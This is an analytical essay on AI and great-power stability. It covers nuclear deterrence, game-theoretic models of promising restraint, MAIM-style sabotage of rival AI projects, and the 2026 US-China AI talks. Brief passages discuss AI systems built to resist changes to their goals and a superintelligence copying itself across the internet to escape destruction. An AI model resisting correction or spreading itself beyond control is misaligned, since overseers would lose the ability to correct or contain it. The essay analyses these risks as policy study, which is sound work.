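Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has 7% of the US population and a minuscule economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it, and American pressure has not made it give up its weapons. Fearon concludes that enormous wealth from AI would give a country little additional ability to conquer a nuclear-armed state. The example slightly overstates how well nuclear weapons deter, because North Korea can also threaten Seoul with ordinary missiles, as Fearon acknowledges. It is also limited because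 nobody has tried to disarm North Korea with advanced AI.

A simple version of the auction shows what AI might change. Suppose a state will accept a risk of nuclear war only up to

stake ÷ loss in a nuclear war

where the stake is what the state would lose by giving way. In the table, B always loses 1,000 points in a nuclear war, and the other numbers are also invented:

| Dispute | A's stake | A's loss in a nuclear war | Most risk A accepts | B's stake | Most risk B accepts |
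|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demands that B's government step down | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 60 | 6% |
| The same demand, after AI helps A to limit the damage | 10 | 100 | 10% | 60 | 6% |
| A makes a minor demand | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 2 | 0.2% |

In the first case B can outbid A, although A may be far richer and stronger. In the second, A outbids B even though it cannot disarm B completely. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute about whether the second case is realistic. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons is of little use, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that limiting the damage makes a threat to escalate more believable.

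The second row depends on the American view, since it assumes that A's losses fall in proportion to the number of warheads that reach it. If losing the first few cities does most of the harm, A's loss might fall only to 500 points. A would then accept a risk of just 2%, and B would still win.

Nuclear weapons are also less effective at protecting territory that matters less to the defender than to the attacker. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize such territory. He thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States would survive such a defeat, but its nuclear weapons would have failed to deter the war.

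### Control without a military victory

State A might be able to dominate state B without defeating its army. Mueller's own chapter lists four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state. Two are military: unstoppable attacks and impenetrable defences. The others are explosive economic growth and tools that could manipulate another country's political system.

Past attempts suggest that nuclear-armed states are hard to control through economic coercion. The United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but Winter-Levy notes that they have had little success changing its behaviour on matters it cares about. He calls the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns against nuclear powers extremely mixed.

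But North Korea has endured poverty and isolation that few governments would choose. A country whose hospitals, factories and banks ran on A's AI might be much more afraid of a threat to switch it off, and would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over the terms of a software contract. In the third row of the table, A wins because B does not care enough about a minor demand to resist it. B might give in to thirty such demands, one at a time, and lose 60 points in total, as many as it would lose if its government fell. B could resist by treating the demands as a single dispute, or by avoiding dependence on A, which is one reason for states to build their own chips and models.

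AI might also help A judge how far it can push B. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could infer some secret decisions from public evidence. If A could estimate the most that B would tolerate, it could keep each demand just below that level. They also describe "trap" situations, in which a move looks good to anyone who cannot plan far enough ahead to see its harm. A state that planned much better than its rival could lead it into such traps.

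Political manipulation is the most extreme possibility. Fearon admits that if an AI could control the minds of B's leaders or win over most of its citizens at will, he does not know what B could do, and B might have bigger problems than its nuclear force. But he considers this fanciful. Social media has already given many groups a reason to spread propaganda, and he thinks its main effect in democracies has been division and distrust. He expects AI to cause more of both, which could weaken B without giving A control of it.

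Economic dependence seems the more likely of these routes, because it requires no new kind of power over people's minds. But it would develop slowly, and B could reduce its dependence at some cost. A state that fears dependence has less reason to bomb a data centre than one that expects to lose its nuclear force next year.

### What leaders believe

B's leaders will have to decide what to do without knowing whether Fearon or Pimpale is right, so their beliefs about AI may matter more than its real abilities, as Mueller argues. He sees no obvious reason for deterrence to become less effective unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

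The same uncertainty affects the two states differently. A needs to be almost certain of success before it tries to disarm B, while B may be afraid even if it thinks A would probably fail. In the earlier example, a 50% chance that A would gain a decisive advantage was enough to justify a highly effective attack. But if B thought its nuclear force had only a 20% chance of failing, and the other numbers stayed the same, *q* would be 0.1 and no attack would be worthwhile.

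Fearon doubts that a leader who became more confident in a first strike would simply launch one. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. Governments could react in less dramatic ways much earlier. Pimpale expects worried governments to build more weapons, rely more on launching as soon as they detect an attack, and target the rival's AI and chip industries. Winter-Levy adds that they might drive mobile launchers faster or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. These steps would make a second-strike force harder to destroy, but also more prone to accidents.

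There is little public evidence from 2026 about what serving officials in either country believe about this. The closest American evidence comes from interviews by Pruet and colleagues with senior national security figures, including several former officials. None was confident they could predict how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee thought officials had enough information but lacked a "visceral belief" in what AI could do. The interviewees were a small group selected by an AI company, and their views concern AI in general more than nuclear forces.

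Evidence from China is even less direct. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has expressed fears about hacking and political security, but he could have those fears even if he were confident in China's nuclear weapons. The Chinese sceptics about language models whom Delaney mentions would probably think China unlikely to lose its nuclear deterrent suddenly. They could change their minds quickly if American systems began to do things they had thought impossible, but China would then have less time to protect its submarines and launchers.

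## Whether the leader can credibly promise restraint

A leading state could make its rival less afraid by promising not to use a decisive advantage against it, if the rival had reason to believe the promise. Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could give its adversaries such a reason. They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten another state's survival, even after getting AI that would make such a threat easy. Sharing the technology or stopping short of superintelligence doesn't count, because a leader that did either would never get the advantage.

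Some Americans might object that reassuring adversaries is a concession. Patell and Guest reply that a preventive war would do the United States great harm even if it won. Restraint lowers the risk of such a war, and the United States gives up only the ability to trample its rivals. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

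### The signalling game

Patell and Guest adapt models by Fearon and Powell. In one of Fearon's, a state tries to show that it will fight if challenged. Here the leader tries to show that it will not attack, and the game has four steps:

1. A is either restrained or aggressive. A knows which, but B does not.
2. A sends a signal of restraint with a cost, *m*.
3. B sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game.
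4. If B waits, A gets a decisive advantage and either uses it against B or forgoes it.

An attack costs each state *c*. If A uses its advantage, B loses *V* and an aggressive A gains *G*, while a restrained A gains nothing. With the invented values *c* = 20, *V* = 100 and *G* = 50, the payoffs before the cost of the signal are:

| Outcome | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −20 | −20 | −20 |
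| B waits and A forgoes its advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B waits and A uses its advantage | 0 | 50 | −100 |

The rival, B, would rather wait if the leader, A, is restrained and fight if A is aggressive. Without a signal, B waits only if it puts the chance that A is aggressive at 20% or less. The game makes it hard for A to reassure B because it assumes that A is certain to get the advantage unless B attacks, and that an attack is certain to prevent this.

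### Costs that an aggressive leader will also pay

A could try to prove its good intentions with a sunk cost, which is money it spends at once and cannot recover whatever it does later, for example on aid to poor countries. In the game, an aggressive leader can copy any such gesture that a restrained one is willing to make, because it has more to gain from avoiding war. A restrained leader would give up as much as 20 points to avoid a war that would lose it 20 (*c*). An aggressive leader would give up as much as 70 (*c* + *G*), because avoiding the war would also keep its chance to gain 50 (*G*).

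Sunk costs make threats more credible than promises of restraint. A state that mobilises its army in a crisis becomes more believable, because a state that cared little about the dispute would have less reason to bear the expense. But the leader that B most fears has the strongest reason to bear the expense of signalling restraint.

Instalment costs, such as the yearly upkeep of a military base abroad, have the same flaw. A pays them in the future, but it pays them whether or not it keeps its promise.

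### Penalties for breaking the promise

A can instead "tie its hands" by arranging to pay *m* only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive leader that used its advantage would then get *G* − *m*, so it holds back when

*m* ≥ *G*

With *G* = 50, a penalty of 30 would be too small to deter an aggressive leader from breaking its promise. The leader would promise restraint, wait until it was strong enough, then break the promise and still gain a net 20 points. A penalty of 50 would remove that gain.

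If the penalty is large enough, both kinds of leader make the promise, and B still cannot tell which kind it faces. B can safely wait anyway, because the penalty would make even an aggressive leader hold back.

The promise reveals A's type only under unusual conditions. An aggressive leader would have to believe that forgoing its advantage would let B catch up, and that this would be at least as bad as a war today. If the penalty were also 70 or more (*G* + *c*), the aggressive leader would refuse to promise restraint and accept immediate war. B would then learn A's type only once the two were at war.

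A reducible cost works like a deposit that A loses only if it breaks its promise. The condition is again that *m* is at least *G*.

| Kind of cost | When A pays | Example | Can it stop an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | A large aid programme | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | No |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Loss of reputation | Yes, if *m* ≥ *G* |
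| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Chips held by another country | Yes, if *m* ≥ *G* |

In ordinary diplomacy, a leader who breaks a public promise usually loses support at home and trust abroad. Neither loss may be large enough to hold the United States to a promise of restraint. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it next time, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation. The United States would still lose something by breaking its promise, because it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have grown rich peacefully and kept its good name. Patell and Guest doubt that this alone would be enough to restrain it.

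The underlying difficulty in credibly promising restraint has been called the power shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer.

### A restrained leader may not stay restrained

B also has to consider that a restrained A could become aggressive later. Suppose B is sure that A is restrained today but sees a probability *p* that it will have turned aggressive by the time it gets its advantage. Waiting then costs B an expected *p* × *V*, and attacking costs *c*, so B attacks when

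*p* > *c* / *V*

With *c* = 20 and *V* = 100, B attacks if *p* is above 20%.

This limit is easy to exceed over several years. If a restrained American government had a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative risk would pass 20% in the fifth year, and every five-year period includes a presidential election. The yearly risk might also rise, since nobody in government has experience with such power. But B only needs the promise to last until it catches up. If that took six months, the risk would be about 2.5% at the same yearly rate.

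Patell and Guest treat a change of type as a problem for tied hands too. By their formula, however, a penalty of 50 would stop even a leader that turned aggressive later, because that leader would still gain nothing by attacking. The 20% limit therefore matters mainly when B is relying on A's good character, or when A's new leaders might value domination at more than the penalty.

The limit rises under less harsh assumptions. If B thinks there is only a 50% chance that AI will give A a decisive advantage, it will tolerate a *p* of up to 40%. If it also expects an attack to remove only half of the danger, it will tolerate up to 80%. A may therefore need to reassure B only a little, which is the best reason for optimism about restraint.

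### Rules for AI systems and for governments

One proposed measure is for American developers to state in their model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave, that the systems must respect other countries' sovereignty. The United States has already pledged to respect it in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China.

This is a weak signal because A could delete the rule as easily as it added it. The signal would be much stronger if A's systems reliably refused to help with conquest, no matter who asked. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee because it would remove the option of trampling B rather than merely discourage it. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. B would also have to verify that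 A's known systems follow the rule and that A has no secret system without it. Even a system that follows the rule might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

The AI might also help build a successor that lacked the rule. To prevent this, each generation of AI would have to refuse to build another without the same guarantee. Such systems would resist some changes to their goals, and many safety researchers think developers need to be able to make those changes to correct mistakes.

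Special chips that limit what an AI system can learn to do might be harder to tamper with, but they could take several years to develop.

Other measures would make it harder for a president to act alone. American presidents have sometimes used "limited" force without asking Congress. The Obama administration argued that the 60-day limit on unauthorised hostilities did not apply to its air strikes on Libya in 2011, and the first Trump administration argued that its 2018 strikes on Syria were not a war in the constitutional sense. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation. It would have to word the law carefully to cover AI attacks. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, but an AI attack might not involve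 them or last that long.

Covert action leaves a larger gap in congressional oversight. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can tell only eight congressional leaders about an operation and keep the wider intelligence committees uninformed indefinitely. Patell and Guest suggest closing these loopholes, giving Congress more information about secret weapons programmes, and appointing officials with a record of caring about other countries' sovereignty.

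Such checks are probably most useful against a change of type, because more people would have to change their minds. If the president and Congress each had an independent 20% chance of turning aggressive, both would do so only 4% of the time. In practice they would often change together, for example if the same party controlled both or the same crisis frightened them. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm B, which might infer that A was about to have such weapons.

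### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

The more speculative proposals try to make the penalty large enough to deter A from breaking its promise. In an escrow arrangement, A gives a third party something valuable, which A loses if it breaks the promise. If A got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then before attacking. Patell and Guest therefore suggest AI chips, which could stay abroad permanently while A used them over the internet. If A attacked B, the host country could seize or destroy them. Amodei worries that undemocratic governments might seize data centres on their territory, and escrow would deliberately give a foreign government that power.

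The chips A deposits would have to be worth at least as much to it as domination, even after AI had made it much richer. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts as one speculative option, since AI could not make them more abundant. A might also take the deposit back by force. If it had a 40% chance of succeeding, the deposit would have to be worth about 83 points, rather than 50, to deter it.

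American policy is moving the other way. On 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

In 1987 Eric Drexler, an early writer on nanotechnology, described another idea, a weapon called an "active shield" that can fire only in response to an attack. B would need proof that A could not remove this restriction and that A had few other weapons. A might also fake an attack on itself so that the shield could fire, and B might hide a real attack so that it could not.

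A simpler lock would disable a missile as soon as it entered B's airspace, so the lock would only have to detect the missile's location. But such a missile could not retaliate against B either. A would probably keep other missiles that could, and B would still have to worry about those.

Automatic penalties would work without a third party. For example, a switch could cut the power to A's military data centres if there were credible evidence that A had struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar rule. If one participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

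B would have a strong incentive to fake the evidence, since it could then shut down A's data centres without firing a missile. Letting a person override the switch would protect A from false alarms but might let A escape the penalty. Patell and Guest add that hackers such as Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed group that has broken into American infrastructure, may already have given China a manual version of the switch.

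They admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today, and that it is far from obvious it should. The measures available now are therefore probably too weak to stop an aggressive leader certain of victory. Stronger ones mostly need technology or political support that does not exist. Several weak measures together might still satisfy a rival with serious doubts about what AI can do.

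### Threats or mutual assurance

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reject this approach in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", and that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They think other states could regard an attempt to dominate through superintelligence as an act of war, and their own threats to sabotage it as self-defence.

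Hendrycks and Khoja's solution is MAIM, in which the threat of sabotage pushes A to accept inspections and limits before the last step of the game. They doubt that wary rivals would agree to halt voluntarily unless those rivals could detect and stop cheating. They also doubt that governments would build the means to do so without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage would provide.

Patell and Guest partly agree with Hendrycks and Khoja. They expect their own measures to be insufficient if B is convinced that A will get a decisive advantage and that A wants to trample it. The two pairs disagree about how often a rival will be that sure. Hendrycks and Khoja offer little evidence that states cannot build trust, and in their Russian example they assume that the United States already has sole control of a superintelligence. But their approach has a clear advantage, because inspections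 backed by sabotage would restrain A while B could still respond to cheating, whereas relying on a promise of restraint would require B to wait until it may be helpless.

Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, wants to avoid threats of preventive attack altogether. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Unlike the promise in Patell and Guest's game, which covers what A does once it has won, this one would apply during the race and bind both A and B. He also proposes demonstrated restraint in using new AI capabilities, and cooperation against dangers both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

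Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to work alone. He also wants better intelligence about Chinese AI, and enough American investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all he wants resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and protecting data centres, greatly strengthening cybersecurity, and preparing society to keep working through disruption. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". He compares resilience to the second-strike forces that he credits with preventing nuclear war during the Cold War.

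His plan depends on AI progress being as gradual as he expects. He also thinks superintelligence will be much more useful in some fields than others, and that many discoveries will need years of testing and manufacturing before they become an advantage. If he is right, promises are easier to believe. A could never win the whole 50-point prize at once, and other states would still be strong enough to punish a broken promise, so a smaller penalty could work. But if progress were sudden, B would have a strong reason to break its own promise when it learned that A was about to pull far ahead.

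Mazarr also disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about well-protected data centres. Mazarr argues that they remove the temptation to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In their view, a state that protected its project while refusing demands for transparency and negotiations would confirm its "belligerent intentions". A government that followed Mazarr's advice would therefore be wise to explain what it was building and keep talking to its rivals during construction.

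### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry said that he and Xi had agreed that the United States and China would hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The quoted passages contain no promise about how either country would use AI against the other.

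On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

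Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was vaguer, with Xinhua reporting that Xi told Trump they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

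Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. The two leaders are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

These steps provide little reassurance by the tests in Patell and Guest's game. A government that went back on them would suffer only some embarrassment, and it could easily dispute the meaning of an unwritten agreement. Human control of military AI does not protect B from domination either, because a president could still order a disarming attack.

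An aggressive leader could accept all of this, so B learns little from A's agreement. Suppose B thinks there is a 25% chance that A is aggressive. B also thinks a restrained leader would agree to such talks 90% of the time and an aggressive one 80% of the time. If A agrees, B's estimate that A is aggressive falls only to about 23%, still above the 20% threshold at which B attacks.

The meetings may be more useful for showing whether American intentions are stable. Patell and Guest recommend continuing diplomacy because each meeting gives the rival new evidence of this. Trump and Xi have already met three times in 2026, but the evidence so far is mixed. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and two months later he announced some. Beijing may welcome the change, but it also has reason to wonder whether he could reverse it as quickly.

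Other American actions in November were less reassuring. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. After the meeting, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, told the newspaper that the United States seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

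This is a fair description, and it is compatible with restraint, since a restrained leader may still try to stay ahead. But Trump's claim that the winner of the race wins everything may lead Beijing to raise its estimate of *G*, what an aggressive United States would gain from domination. A higher estimate would mean that a larger penalty is needed to reassure China.

The incident channel could help even if trust does not improve. For example, if a training run failed and A suspected sabotage, B could use the channel to deny responsibility before A retaliated. Sharing test methods may matter more in the long run, because without a test that both governments accepted, B could not confirm that A's models followed a rule about sovereignty.

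## Whether an attack on an AI project would be timely, effective and limited

If B, the trailing state, does not believe A's promises, it may consider attacking A's AI project. An attack would make B safer only if it came before A's system could prevent it, did damage that A could not quickly repair, and did not start a war that B would regret. Critics of MAIM doubt that B could count on any of these conditions.

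### Whether a rival would know when to attack

B first has to decide which development in A's project would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose as the trigger an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. They distinguish this from current practice, in which people do the research with help from AI.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, objects that this red line is too close to the disaster it should prevent. B might not even notice a recursion in time if it produced superintelligence within weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years.

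A few months could still be too short. Suppose B's spies need three months to confirm that a recursion has begun, its government needs one month to decide, and its forces need two months to prepare. B would then attack after six months, halfway through a recursion that takes a year but too late to stop one that takes five months. B could save two months by preparing in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to do this, because military hackers already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology as part of their job. The other four months are harder to shorten, because B's leaders would be risking a war based on their spies' reports.

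*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack. If A believes this, the threat of sabotage gives it a reason to hurry and to hide its progress.

A's gradual progress also makes it hard for B to tell when A has crossed the line. MIRI expects AI's help to researchers to increase smoothly, and Rendall and colleagues think the important role of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of the process. If A's engineers check a little less of those agents' work each month, there may be no particular day on which the research becomes automated.

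Satellites can photograph a new data centre, but A might cross the line by improving the software on chips it already has. MIRI notes that even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software flaws. A model can also become much more capable after its main training, when developers give it new tools and methods. B would have to judge all this from a distance, partly by interpreting what A's researchers tell one another. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues add that the available tests are imprecise and often wrong.

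According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, B could therefore miss an advance that lets A become dominant, or mistake normal work for a threat and sabotage it. If B demanded more evidence before acting, it would make the second mistake less often but the first more often.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that A has begun a recursion. B's spies will raise the alarm 80% of the time if it has and 10% of the time if it has not. An alarm would then be correct only about 30% of the time. If B also thinks there is a 50% chance that A would use the result to dominate it, the chance of domination, *q*, is about 0.15 after an alarm. With the earlier values (a loss of 100 points from domination and 20 from attacking), even a fully effective attack would not be worthwhile. If inspections reduced false alarms to 2%, an alarm would be correct about 68% of the time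 and *q* would be about 0.34, high enough to make an effective attack worthwhile. The inspections would therefore make alarms rarer, but B would be more likely to attack after one.

Hendrycks and Khoja, like Delaney, think that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive an attack would have to be. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would be useless, but think that governments could start with a rough line and clarify it through regular talks.

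The comparison with critical infrastructure overlooks a difference in how easily a violation can be detected. If a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, everyone would know within minutes, and only the American response would be in doubt. Under MAIM, B may not know whether A has crossed the line. Uncertainty about B's response may make A more careful, but if B is unsure what A has done, it could attack by mistake or too late.

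Inspections would reduce this doubt, and supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade A to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because B would be threatening to punish violations that it could not see without the inspections. B might have to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail. The objection is a little too strong, since B's spies would see something, and B might use an imprecise threat to obtain modest inspections, which would make its later threats more precise. But A would have to agree to the first inspections when B's threat was weakest.

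MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states can monitor these more easily, but a limit on them would also delay some of AI's benefits. The United States has already built many such data centres, so China would have to make it give up something it has, which is usually harder than deterring a new step.

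For now, B seems more likely to act too late than too early. Mazarr says most reports on official Chinese opinion describe a gradual competition, with no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. A visible breakthrough could change these attitudes quickly, but it would leave little time to plan an attack.

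### Whether damage would stop the project

Hendrycks and Khoja give further reasons to think that AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block supplies of the best AI chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take a lot of time and effort, and a company that did so would fall behind its competitors.

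MIRI replies that most attacks would only cause delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore an earlier version. Software that destroys hardware would have to work on different kinds of machines with different owners, who could limit the damage by switching off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

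Missiles have a similar problem, because an attacker would have to hit a large share of the sites. In exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. Even open military strikes had not stopped AI development in any game the essayist had seen, though he admits the sample is small.

Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but A can keep copies of the model's weights elsewhere, and its surviving researchers still know how they built the system. In the example at the beginning, A is four months from finishing and B is six months behind. If progress depended only on chips, destroying 60% of A's chips would stretch its last four months of work to ten, and the two states would finish together. Destroying only 30% would delay A by less than two months, and A would still finish first.

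A could also take chips from other work. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and uses half to train the new system and half to serve customers. If B destroyed 30,000 of the training chips, A could replace them with chips that serve customers. Most customers would lose service, but a government that feared for its survival would probably accept that. To be sure of a long delay, B would have to attack A's whole AI industry, which would be much harder to keep limited than an attack on one project.

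Iran's drone strikes on three Amazon Web Services facilities in March 2026 are the closest real case to an attack on an AI project. Power cuts and water from the fire-suppression systems added to the damage, so an attacker may be able to disable a data centre without destroying its chips directly.

The strikes show much less about a frontier project. A cloud company's customers notice at once when their service stops, but a training run can pause for a week and continue from its last saved version. The sites were also within range of Iranian drones. China would need long-range missiles to hit a data centre in Texas from its own territory, and Washington might mistake those for the start of a nuclear attack. B would also need to know how many months it would gain by attacking a frontier project, which is hard to estimate from damage to three commercial sites.

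Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM can hold back the most dangerous projects for some years while governments build a more reliable system of verification. They do not think it has to stop superintelligence forever. They add that protecting a project against sabotage would use money that A could have spent on research. If rivals threatened to sabotage recursion in particular, A would also have a reason to choose safer methods.

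Whether a delay is enough depends on what B wants. A six-month delay might satisfy a state that hopes to catch up or pull ahead, but a state that fears superintelligence, whoever builds it, gains little unless researchers use the time to make the system safe. Such a state would also have to attack early. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence could easily spread copies of itself across the internet, and after that, bombing its original data centre would achieve little.

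Even effective sabotage might not deter A from pursuing its project. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an argument from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it. A may therefore decide that it might as well continue.

For example, suppose A would gain 50 points by finishing its system and lose 10 points' worth of equipment if B sabotaged it successfully. If sabotage works 80% of the time, A gains 2 points on average by continuing and nothing by halting. B could deter A only if its sabotage worked more than about 83% of the time. If B also attacked other targets, so that A lost 40 points instead of 10, a success rate of 56% would be enough. MIRI expects states to be drawn towards such wider punishment because sabotage alone cannot guarantee that a project will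 fail, and warns that it carries a much greater risk of escalation.

B could instead make halting more attractive to A by offering to stop its own project too. If A valued this agreement at 10 points, it would prefer the agreement to continuing under the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja have something close to this in mind.

### Whether the victim would retaliate

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who made an attack. B sabotages A's project because the project is a threat, and A can fear sabotage without knowing which state would carry it out. But B still has to consider what A would do next. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a race for superintelligence could lead to confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules would be much less clear.

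In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that American nuclear and conventional forces probably do a lot to discourage a large attack on the country's AI industry, which a few small strikes could not cripple. Much the same is true of China. But a state is very unlikely to use nuclear weapons over a corrupted training run. Some level of damage between these extremes would bring a severe response, and even the victim may not know in advance what that level is.

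A could retaliate by damaging B's AI industry. Mueller doubts that this would deter a state that was losing the race, because it might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". Suppose A's AI industry adds 60 points to its power and B's adds 20. If each side destroyed half of the other's industry, A would lose 30 points and B only 10, and A's advantage would shrink from 40 points to 20. B would be poorer but safer from domination. The trade would appeal much less to a government that cared more about its own economy than about the gap in power.

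A would therefore have to threaten something B valued more, such as its military bases or ports. But B might doubt that A would risk a larger war over damaged data centres. If A did attack B's armed forces, B might conclude that a general war had begun.

Announcing exactly which attacks would bring retaliation might make A's threat more believable, but B would also learn how far it could safely go. Mueller notes that in the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats. Putting data centres near cities would also make retaliation more likely, because a strike would kill more people. But Delaney recommends building them in remote places to make MAIM safer, and few governments would want to admit that they were using their own citizens to make a threat credible.

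Retaliation also requires A to know who attacked it, which is much easier after a missile strike than after covert sabotage. However, Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage. B may therefore have to choose between an attack it can deny and one that would delay A long enough to matter.

Better investigators could therefore deter some attacks. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A would trace a cyberattack to it, and a 50% chance that A would then respond with 40 points of harm. B's expected loss from retaliation is 4 points. If the chance of tracing rose to 80%, the expected loss would be 16 points. The covert cyberattack in the earlier example removed only 7.5 points of danger, so B would hold back.

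Sabotage that A never discovers can also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that hackers might secretly weaken one side before a confrontation, leaving both sides confident of winning. B would know about a weakness in A's defences that A was unaware of, so A could take risks it would otherwise avoid.

An attacker's other options affect how limited the conflict would be. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer an outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Protecting an AI project against small attacks would usually make an attack less likely, but it could leave a desperate country with only large ones.

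### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller groups the ways to prevent such an attack into three approaches. They correspond closely to the attack rule, in which B attacks if *s* × *q* × *V* is greater than *c*:

| Approach | What the leader can do | Effect on the rival's decision | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Hide, harden and duplicate facilities, and prepare to rebuild them | Lowers *s*, the share of the danger an attack removes | The leader pays at once, and the rival can attack whatever is still weak |
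| Threaten | Promise to retaliate | Raises *c*, the cost of attacking | The rival may doubt the threat or expect to stay hidden |
| Reassure | Share technology, allow inspections or offer other benefits | Lowers *q*, the chance of domination | The rival may not believe it, or may use what it learns to attack |

Mueller's category of protection includes destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. Doing this to a nuclear power could start the war it was meant to prevent.

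Protection works best if attacking also takes substantial resources or carries serious risk. If a cyberattack took few resources and carried little risk, B could keep trying even with a tiny chance of success. Threats of retaliation help by adding risk, but only if A can find out who is responsible.

Small improvements in all three can be enough to stop B. With *V* = 100, *q* = 0.25, *s* = 1 and *c* = 20, B gains 5 points by attacking. If A lowers *s* to 0.9 and *q* to 0.23, and raises *c* to 21, the benefit of attacking falls to 20.7 points, slightly less than the cost. Any one of these changes alone would not stop B.

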